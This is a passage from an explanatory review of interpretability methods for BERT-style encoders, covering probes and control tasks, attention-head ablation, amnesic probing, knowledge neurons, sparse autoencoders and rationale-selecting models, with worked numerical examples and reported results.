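| "season" | (2, 1) | 2 |

"Eight" and "four" are 2 apart, while "season" is 8 away from "four", so a map would show the two numbers together and "season" far off. But the head gives "four" the same score as "season", and "eight" gets a probability of 0.96. The answer depends on a difference in the second coordinate, which contributes little to the distances, so a map based on overall distance can miss it. A probe trained to distinguish right numbers from wrong ones might find the layer where they separate, but neither team trained one.

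### Why the two studies disagree about matching

Ramnath and colleagues conclude that BERT matches the question with the passage in its early layers, whereas van Aken and colleagues place this step after the middle layers. Both groups studied BERT-base on SQuAD, so their conclusions probably differ because they measured different things.

Suppose that at layer 3 the model compares "UK" in the passage with "UK" in the question and adds the result to the vector of "detention". Before layer 3, the passage's "UK" vector is important because the answer depends on it. Afterwards, the "detention" vector contains the information, so changing the "UK" vector might not affect the answer, and its importance would fall. But the two "UK" vectors may still be close together, and later layers may bring them even closer. Importance would then be high before the comparison and closeness high after it, although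 both methods describe the same process.

Two words whose vectors are far apart can match well in an attention head, because the head multiplies the vectors by its query and key matrices before comparing them. So words that are far apart on a map may still influence each other.

This explanation reconciles the two studies, but neither tested it, and the maps of the Broncos question only partly fit it. Question, passage and answer words mixed at layer 4, but in the later layers the question words moved away from the answer and the words around it. In van Aken and colleagues' maps, by contrast, the question joined the supporting sentence in the higher layers. With so few maps, it's hard to know which pattern is more typical.

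### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so a good score might reflect what the probe has learned rather than what BERT represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if the hidden states preserve all the information in the text, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Grammar, for example, can be worked out from the text alone.

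To measure this, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label. "Walk" might get the label "adverb" and keep it in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses "walk" to show why this matters. A probe could label it as a verb just by memorising the word, without using any information about its role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang define

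$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on random labels}$$

They tested probes on ELMo, an encoder from shortly before BERT that uses LSTMs. These are some of the results for parts of speech, in percent:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

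All three look equally good on the real labels, but the large network could memorise nearly all the random ones too. Its 97.3% is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

Selectivity also affects comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe memorise. Accuracy by layer can therefore partly reflect how easily the probe identifies words at each layer.

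van Aken and colleagues used a neural network as their probe and report no random-label test. Their comparison between fine-tuned and original models is less exposed to this objection, because a difference between two models can't come from the probe's ability alone. The rise and fall of a single curve is more doubtful.

Random labels aren't a perfect test either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on a random task comes entirely from the probe. Each random label belongs to a particular word, and hidden states contain information about which word they stand for. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers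 should weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, because it's easy to do well on either one alone.

Abdelhalim and colleagues ran a similar check on BERT's input vectors. They trained a program to predict properties that people associate with things, then repeated this with shuffled properties. On one dataset, the score was 0.25 for the real properties and 0.10 for the shuffled ones, and a perfect match would have scored 0.27. The shuffled score is well below the real one, although they describe the two as close. Still, some of the original score clearly came from the structure of the dataset, because it fell only to 0.23 when they replaced just the categories that things belong to with random ones.

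### Information that is present but unused

Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is there. The hidden state of "detention" probably reveals that the word is a singular noun, but the model may not need this to answer the question. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that models can encode linguistic properties even when their main task doesn't require them. Tenney and colleagues had already cautioned that finding a pattern "does not tell us how it is used".

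BERT sometimes uses the information a probe finds. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) cites work from 2022 showing that BERT relies on a linear encoding of singular and plural when a verb has to agree with its noun. Showing this requires removing or changing the information and checking whether the output changes, which a probe alone does not do.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, ask how much of a hidden state a property accounts for. Their "encoding probe" works in the opposite direction from an ordinary one. It predicts the hidden state from known features of the word, such as its part of speech, its place in the sentence's grammar and a standard vector for its meaning. They then leave out one group of features and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. If $E$ is the share of the variation that the probe can't predict, a group's contribution is

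$$E_{\text{without the group}}-E_{\text{all features}}$$

Ordinary probes and encoding probes can give very different results. In a speech model fine-tuned to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from the top layers, but in the encoding probe those sounds explained almost none of the variation in the hidden states. For BERT-base, leaving out the word vectors worsened the encoding probe's predictions more than leaving out grammar did, though both mattered. Grammar improved the predictions even when the probe already had the word vectors, which is evidence against the suspicion that probes detect grammar only by recognising words.

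Shen and colleagues caution that a group's contribution also depends on how many values describe it, and that their method is purely observational. A small contribution doesn't mean the model ignores the information. In the example with "eight" and "four", the number that determines the answer accounts for very little of the variation between the vectors.

In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) looked for structure in the layers without training a probe. For each token, they checked whether the length of the other tokens' vectors depends on how closely those vectors align with the token's own. They call the token a repelling magnet if vectors pointing the same way tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long. The names are metaphors for a correlation and don't refer to actual forces between tokens.

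In English texts, words such as "the" and "was" were mostly repelling magnets in the early layers of BERT and four other models. This fits the idea that early layers process grammar, though it is less direct evidence than a probe that recovers grammatical labels. Liu and colleagues also deleted strong magnets, which worsened part-of-speech tagging in the early layers and sentiment analysis in the late ones.

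They then compared answer tokens with all other tokens in a BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD. They found no significant difference up to layer 8, but from layer 9 the answer tokens were more repelling. On a scale where −1 would be complete separation, the correlation was −0.60 at layer 9, −0.94 at layer 10 and −0.999 at layer 12. This agrees with the last phase described by van Aken and colleagues, and it is based on SQuAD's validation set rather than a few maps. But answer tokens make up less than 3% of the text, and most of the others are ordinary words that were never plausible answers. The result therefore doesn't show at which layer the model separates "eight" from "four".

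## Can interventions inside the model reveal its computation?

A probe can find entity types in BERT's hidden states even if the model never uses them. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing something and comparing the output with the normal one. Deletion tests and edited passages change the text, while the experiments below mostly change the model itself, by switching off attention heads, erasing a property from the hidden states or silencing a few neurons.

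If researchers change part of a model and the output changes a lot, the model depended on that part, but this alone doesn't show what the part does. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the model may normally use the part but produce a similar output without it.

### Switching off attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then gave each head $h$ in a layer a switch $\xi_h$, which is 1 for on and 0 for off:

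$$\text{output}=\sum_h \xi_h\,\text{Att}_h(x)$$

Michel and colleagues switched off each of the 144 heads one at a time. Removing most of them made little difference, and accuracy sometimes rose. They also switched off all but the best head in one layer at a time. The largest drop in accuracy was 0.96 points, in layer 9, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

To remove heads from the whole model, they ranked them by how strongly the model's error $\mathcal{L}$ responds to a tiny turn of each switch:

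$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\xi_h}\right|$$

They then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest scores. They could remove about 40% of the heads without a noticeable loss on MNLI, and up to 60% (about 86 heads) on the SST-2 film reviews. The sentiment model's accuracy dropped sharply when they removed more.

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads more gently, by giving every token the same attention weight, so a disabled head still passed on an average of the text. Some heads lowered performance. Disabling the worst one raised the score by 0.1 to 1.2 points, depending on the task, and disabling the whole first layer raised accuracy on RTE, a small dataset similar to MNLI, by 3.2 points.

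These gains are less impressive than they sound. The 3.2-point gain on RTE amounts to about nine of the 277 validation examples, and it was the best result from trying all 12 layers on those same examples. But Kovaleva and colleagues also report that disabling a random head helped on average on RTE and one other task, and picking the best result can't explain an average improvement.

For question answering, *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) reports removing whole types of attention head from BERT-large and testing it on SQuAD without retraining. Removing all the vertical heads, where most tokens attend to the same few tokens, lowered accuracy by less than 1.5%. This fits the theory that attention to the separator mostly does nothing. Removing all the diagonal heads, which attend to neighbouring tokens, stopped the model from working. The model probably can't process a passage without information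 about which words are next to each other, so this result doesn't show that neighbouring words decide which answer it picks.

### How redundancy hides a head's role

Suppose two heads both detect that "UK" occurs in the question and the passage, and later layers need this information from only one of them. In this made-up example, the model gives "detention" a probability of 0.90 with both heads on, 0.89 with either one off, and 0.30 with both off. Someone who tests one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though together they account for most of the model's confidence.

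Testing pairs would reveal this, but BERT-base has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three, and the backup might involve more than three heads. Ranking heads by $I_h$ doesn't solve the problem, because it measures the effect of a tiny change to one head while all the others are on, so both heads in the example could get a low score. Kadem and Zheng add that later parts of the network can compensate for a missing head, so a head's importance depends on what else is present. The results of Michel and colleagues therefore show that many heads are dispensable, but not that the model doesn't use them.

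Switching off a head can also exaggerate its role. The later layers may never have received zeros from that head during training, so the output may suffer because their input is unfamiliar. Kadem and Zheng describe a common remedy, which is to replace the head's output with its average over a dataset.

Sometimes an intervention and an attention map together suggest what a head does. Kovaleva and colleagues found that their models for RTE and for STS-B, a task of rating how similar two sentences are, both relied on the same two heads, one in layer 2 and one in layer 4. In these heads' attention maps for random inputs, words that occurred in both sentences had high weights. Both models were probably comparing the sentences word by word, which is an easy shortcut on such tasks. The combined evidence is more convincing than a map or an accuracy drop alone, but they couldn't find a similar interpretation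 for the heads that mattered on other tasks.

### Erasing a property from the hidden states

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information instead of parts. They began with a linear probe for one property, such as entity type. The probe relies on certain directions in the 768-dimensional space, and they deleted these from every hidden state. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the cleaned hidden state is

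$$h'=h-(w\cdot h)\,w$$

They then trained a new probe on the cleaned vectors, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they checked whether BERT could still predict words from what was left.

The earlier example with "eight", "four" and "season" shows why intervening can reveal more than probing. Their vectors were (10, 3), (10, 1) and (2, 1), and the start score was twice the second coordinate. A probe can identify number words perfectly from the first coordinate, but setting that coordinate to zero leaves the scores at 6, 2 and 2, so the output head doesn't use it. Setting the second coordinate to zero gives all three words a score of 0, so the model can no longer choose between them.

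Deleting directions does some damage whatever information they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. These are their results for BERT-base, in percent. Before any deletion, the model predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Words correct without the property | Words correct after random deletion |
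|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entity type | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Deleting entity types lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 10.9 points, compared with 1.4 for deleting random directions, so BERT does use this information to predict words. Probes detect phrase boundaries almost as accurately as entity types, but deleting phrase boundaries did not lower prediction accuracy. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant link between probe accuracy and a property's importance for prediction ($p=0.87$), although six properties are too few to rule one out.

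They also list grammatical relations among the properties that BERT needs, but the evidence for this is weak. The procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random was nearly as destructive. Restoring the correct relations, with some retraining, brought accuracy back to only 73.8%, so the deletion must have removed other information as well. For entity types, the same check brought accuracy back to 96.1%.

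In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was masked, as in most of pre-training, BERT's accuracy was 57.7% before any deletion. Deleting entity types lowered this to 48.4%, and deleting phrase boundaries now also reduced accuracy slightly more than deleting random directions did. So masking the word can change whether a test finds that BERT uses a property.

The method deletes only information that a linear probe can find. Elazar and colleagues also applied it just before the word-prediction layer, and they suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries before that point. They tested word prediction, so the results don't directly show what information a model fine-tuned for extraction or question answering needs.

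### Measuring the effect of a concept by editing reviews

Erasing "service" from a sentiment model's hidden states might seem to show how much the model cares about service in a restaurant review. But the damage could be larger or smaller than the effect of actually changing the service. CEBaB, a benchmark that Eldar Abraham and colleagues published in 2022, makes it possible to check. People edited short restaurant reviews so that one aspect changed (food, service, ambiance or noise) and the rest stayed the same. For a model $f$, the effect of the change is

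$$f(x_{\text{edited}})-f(x)$$

In a made-up example, a model gives "Delicious pasta, but the waiters were rude" a 0.55 probability of being positive, and 0.90 when "rude" is replaced with "friendly". The real effect of service on the model's prediction for this review is therefore 0.35. An explanation method that estimates the effect at 0.10 without using the edited review is off by 0.25.

CEBaB avoids a problem with judging highlights by eye, because it checks explanations against the model's own behaviour. It is fairer than deleting words, since the edited reviews are normal sentences. However, the result depends on the quality of the edits, and an editor who makes the waiters friendly may make the whole review sound warmer. CEBaB also can't show how the model computes the effect of an edit.

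### Do a few neurons hold a fact?

Removing attention heads leaves BERT's feed-forward networks intact. Each of these networks expands a token's vector into 3,072 numbers, each of which is the activation of one neuron. The network then multiplies each activation by that neuron's learned vector and adds the results. One can therefore think of the network as a memory, where a neuron responds to a pattern and the network retrieves that neuron's vector.

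Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that hold particular facts. They gave BERT-base sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a masked word, and scored each neuron with a version of Integrated Gradients. If $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P$ is the probability of "Dublin", the score is

$$\text{Attr}(w)=\bar{w}\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

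They kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. To filter out neurons that respond to the wording, they repeated this with other phrasings of the same fact and kept only the neurons that met the threshold for most phrasings.

For 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen simply by how active they were lowered the probability by only 1.5%.

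Dai and colleagues adjusted their filter until the average was between two and five neurons per fact, so the figure of about four is partly their own choice. The 29% drop in probability is relative, so if "Dublin" started at 0.50, it would fall to 0.355, which might be enough to remain the model's answer.

A more serious problem is that the score selects neurons for the same effect that the experiment then tests. The formula changes only one neuron, so by completeness that neuron's score is $P(\bar{w})-P(0)$, the drop in probability when it is switched off. The check on text from the web is more independent. The chosen neurons had an average activation of 0.485 when a text mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the second part masked, and 0.019 when it mentioned only the first.

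Even so, it isn't clear that these neurons respond to the fact. The two texts that most activated the neurons for Dublin both contain the phrase "capital and largest city". A sentence that calls Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland activated them much less. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons respond to the relation "capital of", but the neurons might just respond to the word "capital".

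In 2024, Jingcheng Niu and colleagues argued that "knowledge" is too strong a word for what these neurons contain. They found that the same methods also locate neurons for grammatical patterns, such as agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. Edits meant to change a fact didn't carry over reliably to synonyms or to the same fact stated in reverse. In their view, the neurons hold patterns of word use. The measured drops in probability are compatible with this view, which differs only in how it describes the neurons' contents.

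### Why a single neuron can mislead

Researchers usually try to find out what a neuron does by listing the texts that activate it most and looking for a common theme. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that this can easily go wrong with BERT, because the texts that most activated a neuron could have a clear theme in one dataset and a quite different one in another. Someone who had used only one dataset would have given the neuron a simple but wrong label. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and found that it also affects directions that combine several neurons.

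They blamed the illusion partly on the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of the sentences people might write. For example, a neuron might respond to any list of names with numbers. The texts that activate it most might all be sports results in a set of news articles, and election results in an encyclopedia. Both patterns are real, but neither describes the full range of text the neuron responds to.

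*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes the tendency of one neuron to respond to several unrelated concepts as a core problem for explaining a network neuron by neuron. One proposed explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so some neurons have to represent several.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If concepts share neurons, it might help to describe each hidden state as a combination of a few directions chosen from a much larger set. A sparse autoencoder learns such a set. It is a small separate network, trained on hidden states from a finished model, that turns each hidden state $h$ into a longer list $z$ and then tries to rebuild $h$ from it:

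$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{h}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is a feature. It has a direction, which is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and a value that measures how strongly it is active for this token. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|h-\hat{h}\|^2+\lambda\,\Omega(z)\right]$$

where the first term is the error in rebuilding $h$, $\Omega$ penalises having many active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Some versions simply keep the $k$ largest values and set the rest to zero.

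Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has learned features for sport, money and transfer fees, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could describe the hidden state exactly as either 3 of sport plus 4 of money or 5 of transfer fees. The penalty favors the second description because it has only one active feature, so the result doesn't show that the model itself treats transfer fees as a single concept. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, likewise stress that the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, and that whether the features match the model's real structure is a separate question.

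### Features in text classifiers and entity recognition

Researchers have built most sparse autoencoders for models that generate text, but *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) trains one on a BERT-base model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science or technology. The autoencoder turns each 768-number hidden state into 6,144 features, of which only eight can be active for any token. One feature, for example, responds to sports statistics, and when an article activates it, the model usually correctly classifies the article as sports.

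The 6,144 features are too many to read through, so their tool ranks them by how often they are active for a given result. A developer can look up the features most often active when the model predicts "business" but the right label is "science or technology". This could reveal a shortcut that no one had thought of, but the ranking only measures correlation. The feature for sports statistics would rank highly for the sports label even if the model relied on team names.

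Five PhD students who worked on interpretability tried the tool and generally liked it, but some doubted the features. Certain features had no clear meaning, and others didn't respond as expected when the students typed in their own text. One reason is that a token's hidden state depends on the whole article, while the tool showed only a few words around the token. One student said the tool "will be limited by the quality of the SAEs" (sparse autoencoders).

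Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, also tested features by removing them. They worked with seven language models, each fine-tuned on four classification datasets. Their autoencoder reads the hidden state of a single token, which for BERT would be the classification token, and learns together with a small classifier that has to reproduce the model's decisions from some of the features. To measure the effect of feature $j$, they compared the model's output probabilities with and without it:

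$$\text{TVD}_j=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\|f(\hat{h})-f(\hat{h}\setminus j)\bigr\|_1$$

If removing a feature moves 0.3 of the probability from one label to another, its effect is 0.3. The researchers averaged this effect over all texts and, separately, over only the texts where the feature was active. The difference matters for rare features, because one that shifts the output by 0.4 in 5% of texts has an overall average of only 0.02, even though it may decide the outcome for the people who wrote those texts.

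Their features were more coherent than those from the four other methods they compared but ranked second on effect, which they describe as a trade-off between coherence and effect. To measure coherence, they used Sentence-BERT, itself a BERT-based model, to judge whether sentences that activate the same feature are similar.

These effects also apply to a model that runs on rebuilt hidden states, which are never quite the originals. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild and changing only the feature:

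$$h'=h+W_{\text{dec}}(z'-z)$$

where $z'$ is the edited list of features. Otherwise, some of the measured effect may come from the rebuilding error.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) studied entity recognition in two text generators, Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1. They measured how well the activations of each neuron or autoencoder feature separate the entity types, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Gemma, neurons averaged 0.308, an autoencoder with about 16,000 features reached 0.581, and one with about 65,000 reached 0.621. Features therefore separate the types better than neurons do, but still with some overlap. The scale also gives a perfect score to anything that is active for only one type, which might inflate the scores of rarely active features.

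The remaining overlap affected their interventions. When they weakened activations in proportion to how typical they were of the unwanted concept, editing features was more precise than editing neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched the most active features off completely, editing features was better in only 19 of 40. None of these experiments used an encoder, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage would carry over to a BERT entity tagger.

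### When ordinary probes do as well

If features are the concepts a model uses, they should be useful for something. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse features make better probes, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and mainly the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained five ordinary kinds of probe and kept the one that did best on validation data. They then repeated the selection with probes on sparse features added to the options.

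With plenty of training data, the developer would have switched to sparse features on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have dropped slightly. Sparse features didn't help more when data was scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, although Kantamneni and colleagues had expected them to. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language, probes on sparse features often did worse than a simple linear probe.

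One of those tasks was to recognise whether a sentence mentions a living room. The probe used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature slightly improved the probe's ranking of the altered sentences, so some of the other features were probably misleading. Researchers could tell which features to remove only because they were labelled, which is a modest point in favour of readable features.

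Other researchers have reported better results for classifying text with sparse features. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the apparent advantage shrinks if the ordinary probe can also combine information from all tokens, though this doesn't explain every difference between the studies. They recommend an ordinary probe when a developer already knows what to look for. Sparse autoencoders make more sense for exploring a model without a fixed question.

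Their survey also cites experiments on networks with random weights. In several settings, features from these untrained networks had interpretability scores similar to those from trained networks. In those settings, the scores are poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

### Edits that work by the wrong route

An intervention can change the output as predicted and still give the wrong idea of how the model works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues. To illustrate it, suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but no later part of the model uses it. The second affects the output but is 0 for every normal text, so the model makes its decision elsewhere.

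A researcher suspects that the direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ carries sentiment. She takes a positive review, with hidden state (1, 0), and replaces its component along $v$ with the one from a negative review, (−1, 0). The result is

$$(1,0)-\sqrt{2}\,v=(1,0)-(1,1)=(0,-1)$$

The researcher's edit has set the second number to −1, which changes the output through a pathway that the model never uses on its own. She sees the new output and wrongly concludes that she has found the model's sentiment direction.

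Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a strict standard that would exclude such cases because it requires an explanation to cover the complete causal pathway from input to output. Their example is attention heads in text generators that help continue a repeated pattern such as "ABABA". These heads find an earlier "A" and attend to whatever followed it. That is only one step, and the standard also requires explaining how the model detects the repeating pattern and how attending to the earlier "B" leads it to output "B".

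A full account of how the model answers the detention question would identify the heads that compare "UK" in the question with "UK" in the passage, and show how their output reaches the vector of the first "detention" and raises its start score. Researchers could test each step by experiment. For example, they could run the model on a passage that says "US" instead, copy the output of the heads thought to make the comparison into the original run, and check whether the start score falls. Copying the output of other heads should make much less difference.

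None of the experiments above traces an answer in this way through an encoder fine-tuned for extraction or question answering. The head removals on SQuAD come closest to the task, but they show only that the model needs heads that attend to neighbouring tokens. The knowledge neurons were found in a model that fills in blanks, and the entity recognition interventions were performed on text generators. A successful trace for "detention" would also have to be checked on other questions, since the model might use different heads when the answer is a date or when the passage phrases the matching text differently.

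## Can an encoder be built to be readable, and what does it cost?

Developers could build a model that people can read from the start, instead of explaining one after it is finished. A medical checklist that adds two points for a fever and one for a cough is readable in this way. It isn't obvious how much accuracy would be lost by using this approach for language tasks.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She thinks that doing the latter is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause great harm, and that the supposed loss of accuracy from readable models is often a myth. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box and says that most people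 who use machine learning don't try to build a readable model.

Rudin's examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. In a table of criminal records, columns such as age and number of previous arrests already have a clear meaning, so a short formula may lose little accuracy. The opposing view is that readable models do lose accuracy on language tasks, because a word's meaning depends on its context and BERT combines words in ways that nobody has named. The table of known words for named entity recognition fits this view. Anyone can read it, but it scored about 25 points below BERT on CoNLL-2003.

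Several designs lie between a word table and an ordinary BERT model, and they differ in how much of the model a person can read.

### Selecting words before predicting

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, divided a model into two networks. A selector reads the whole text and picks some of the words, and a predictor sees only those words. Nobody tells the selector which words to pick. If $y$ is the correct rating for text $x$, and $z_t$ is 1 if the selector picks word $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, training minimises the expected value of

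$$\|\text{enc}(z,x)-y\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the predictor's error. The second penalises every selected word, and the third penalises every switch between selected and unselected words. The penalty for a phrase of four words in the middle of a text is $4\lambda_1+2\lambda_2$, while the penalty for four separate words is $4\lambda_1+8\lambda_2$, so training favours selecting short phrases.

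Lei and colleagues tested recurrent networks on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For appearance, the selector picked 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these were in sentences that annotators had marked as describing appearance. Picking a similar number of words by attention weight gave 80.6%. For palate, the selector reached 80.2% and attention weight 65.3%.

These percentages measure plausibility. The design also prevents the predictor from using any word that the selector left out, which highlighting words for a finished model doesn't do.

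This guarantee is limited because the selector reads the whole review, so it can work out the rating itself and pass it on through its choice of words. Suppose it learns to pick a comma from every good review and a full stop from every bad one. The predictor would then be right every time while depending only on the selected mark, but a user who saw a highlighted comma would learn nothing about why the model rated the review as good.

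*Rationalization through Concepts* (2021) describes a countermeasure by Mo Yu and colleagues (2019) and uses it as a baseline. The method adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words, and the selector is trained to make that network fail. If the selector picked only commas, the third network could predict the label from unselected words like "delicious", so the selector would have to pick the real evidence. Its reasons for picking those words would still be hidden, though. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about both parts of such models, since both are neural networks.

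With BERT, information can also leak between words. *It Takes Two Flints to Make a Fire* (Tang and Surdeanu, 2022) adapted the method to relation extraction with SpanBERT. The adapted model had an F1 of 69.1 on TACRED, compared with 70.1 for ordinary SpanBERT. But it selected roughly 17 times as many words as hand-written rules needed for the same relations, so the selection explained very little.

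The selected words' hidden states also came from an encoder that processed the whole sentence, so they could contain information from words that weren't selected. Lei and colleagues had avoided this by giving the predictor its own encoder, which received only the selected words. Tang and Surdeanu report that a single shared encoder performed better, possibly in part because of this extra information.

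### Using rules to guide the selection

Tang and Surdeanu's own model uses rules to learn which words to select. It first replaces the two entities with their types, such as "person" and "city", so it can't rely on names. An explanation classifier then marks each of the other words as important or unimportant. A relation classifier averages the hidden states of the important words, combines this average with the entities' hidden states, and predicts the relation.

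One hand-written rule finds a place of birth when "was born in" stands between a person and a city. If a rule gives the right relation for a training sentence, the rule's words serve as labels for the explanation classifier. The rules match only 20.7% of the TACRED training sentences that contain a relation, so the program has to create labels for the rest.

Suppose the explanation classifier scores "born" at 0.86 and "in" at 0.25. The program marks words above 0.8 as important and words below 0.2 as unimportant, and tries both options for words in between. If the relation classifier scores the right relation at 0.8 with "born" alone and at 0.5 with "born in", the program uses "born" alone as the label.

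These are the results on TACRED, including two sets of rules that the program generated from the model's explanations:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 85.8 | 24.2 | 37.8 |
| Ordinary SpanBERT | 70.0 | 70.2 | 70.1 |
| SpanBERT with rule-guided selection | 72.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| Rules generated from training sentences | 49.4 | 30.3 | 37.5 |
| Hand-written rules and rules generated from test sentences | 65.3 | 71.6 | 68.3 |

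The rule-guided model did about as well as ordinary SpanBERT; the difference between them was smaller than the variation between training runs. On CoNLL04, a smaller dataset whose sentences often contain several relations, it gained nearly 4 points. Tang and Surdeanu think that selecting words helped the model focus on the right relation. Training took about six times as long per batch, but running the finished model took no longer.

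Tang and Surdeanu also marked the important words by hand in 100 test sentences that no rule matched. The model's selections agreed with theirs at an F1 of 62.1, compared with 36.5 for the best post-hoc method and 18.1 for LIME. This again tests plausibility, and the rules had taught the model to select the kind of words people choose.

They didn't test faithfulness, because they consider the model faithful by design. But the hidden state of "born" may contain information from the rest of the sentence. A separate classifier first decides whether the sentence contains any relation, using the classification token, which can draw on every word. About 80% of TACRED examples contain no relation, so for most of them the highlighted words don't explain the main decision, which is whether a relation exists.

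One of the model's errors shows why this is a problem. A sentence stated that Benjamin Chertoff was not a close relative of Michael Chertoff, but the model predicted a family relation without marking any words. The model had no access to their shared surname. It may have relied on both entities being people, or on information from "relative" that their hidden states had picked up, but the explanation doesn't show which.

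The generated rules are more readable than the neural model. Each one combines the marked words with their grammatical links to the two entities, and an expert can correct a bad rule without affecting the others. But the rules from the training sentences had an F1 of only 37.5, partly because they require exact word matches. Adding rules from the test sentences to the hand-written ones brought the score close to SpanBERT's, but the neural model had to process those sentences first to generate the rules. A rule set used on new text without the neural model would therefore be far less accurate.

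### Written reasons as input

Murty, Koh and Liang (2020), in *ExpBERT*, gave a model reasons that people had written. To find married couples in text, they wrote 40 statements about a pair of people, such as paraphrases of "they are married". A BERT model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another compared each statement with the text. A final classifier used the results, along with BERT's comparison of the text with a description of each possible relation. These are the F1 scores on three relation datasets:

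| Information from the statements | Spouse | Disease | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| One probability per statement | 58.4 | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| 768 numbers per statement | 63.5 | 52.4 | 67.9 |

Murty and colleagues lost much of the useful information when they reduced BERT's response to a number people could interpret, such as a probability of 0.9 that two people are married. The full vectors of 768 numbers, which people cannot read, produced about half of the gain on Spouse, four fifths on TACRED and all of it on Disease.

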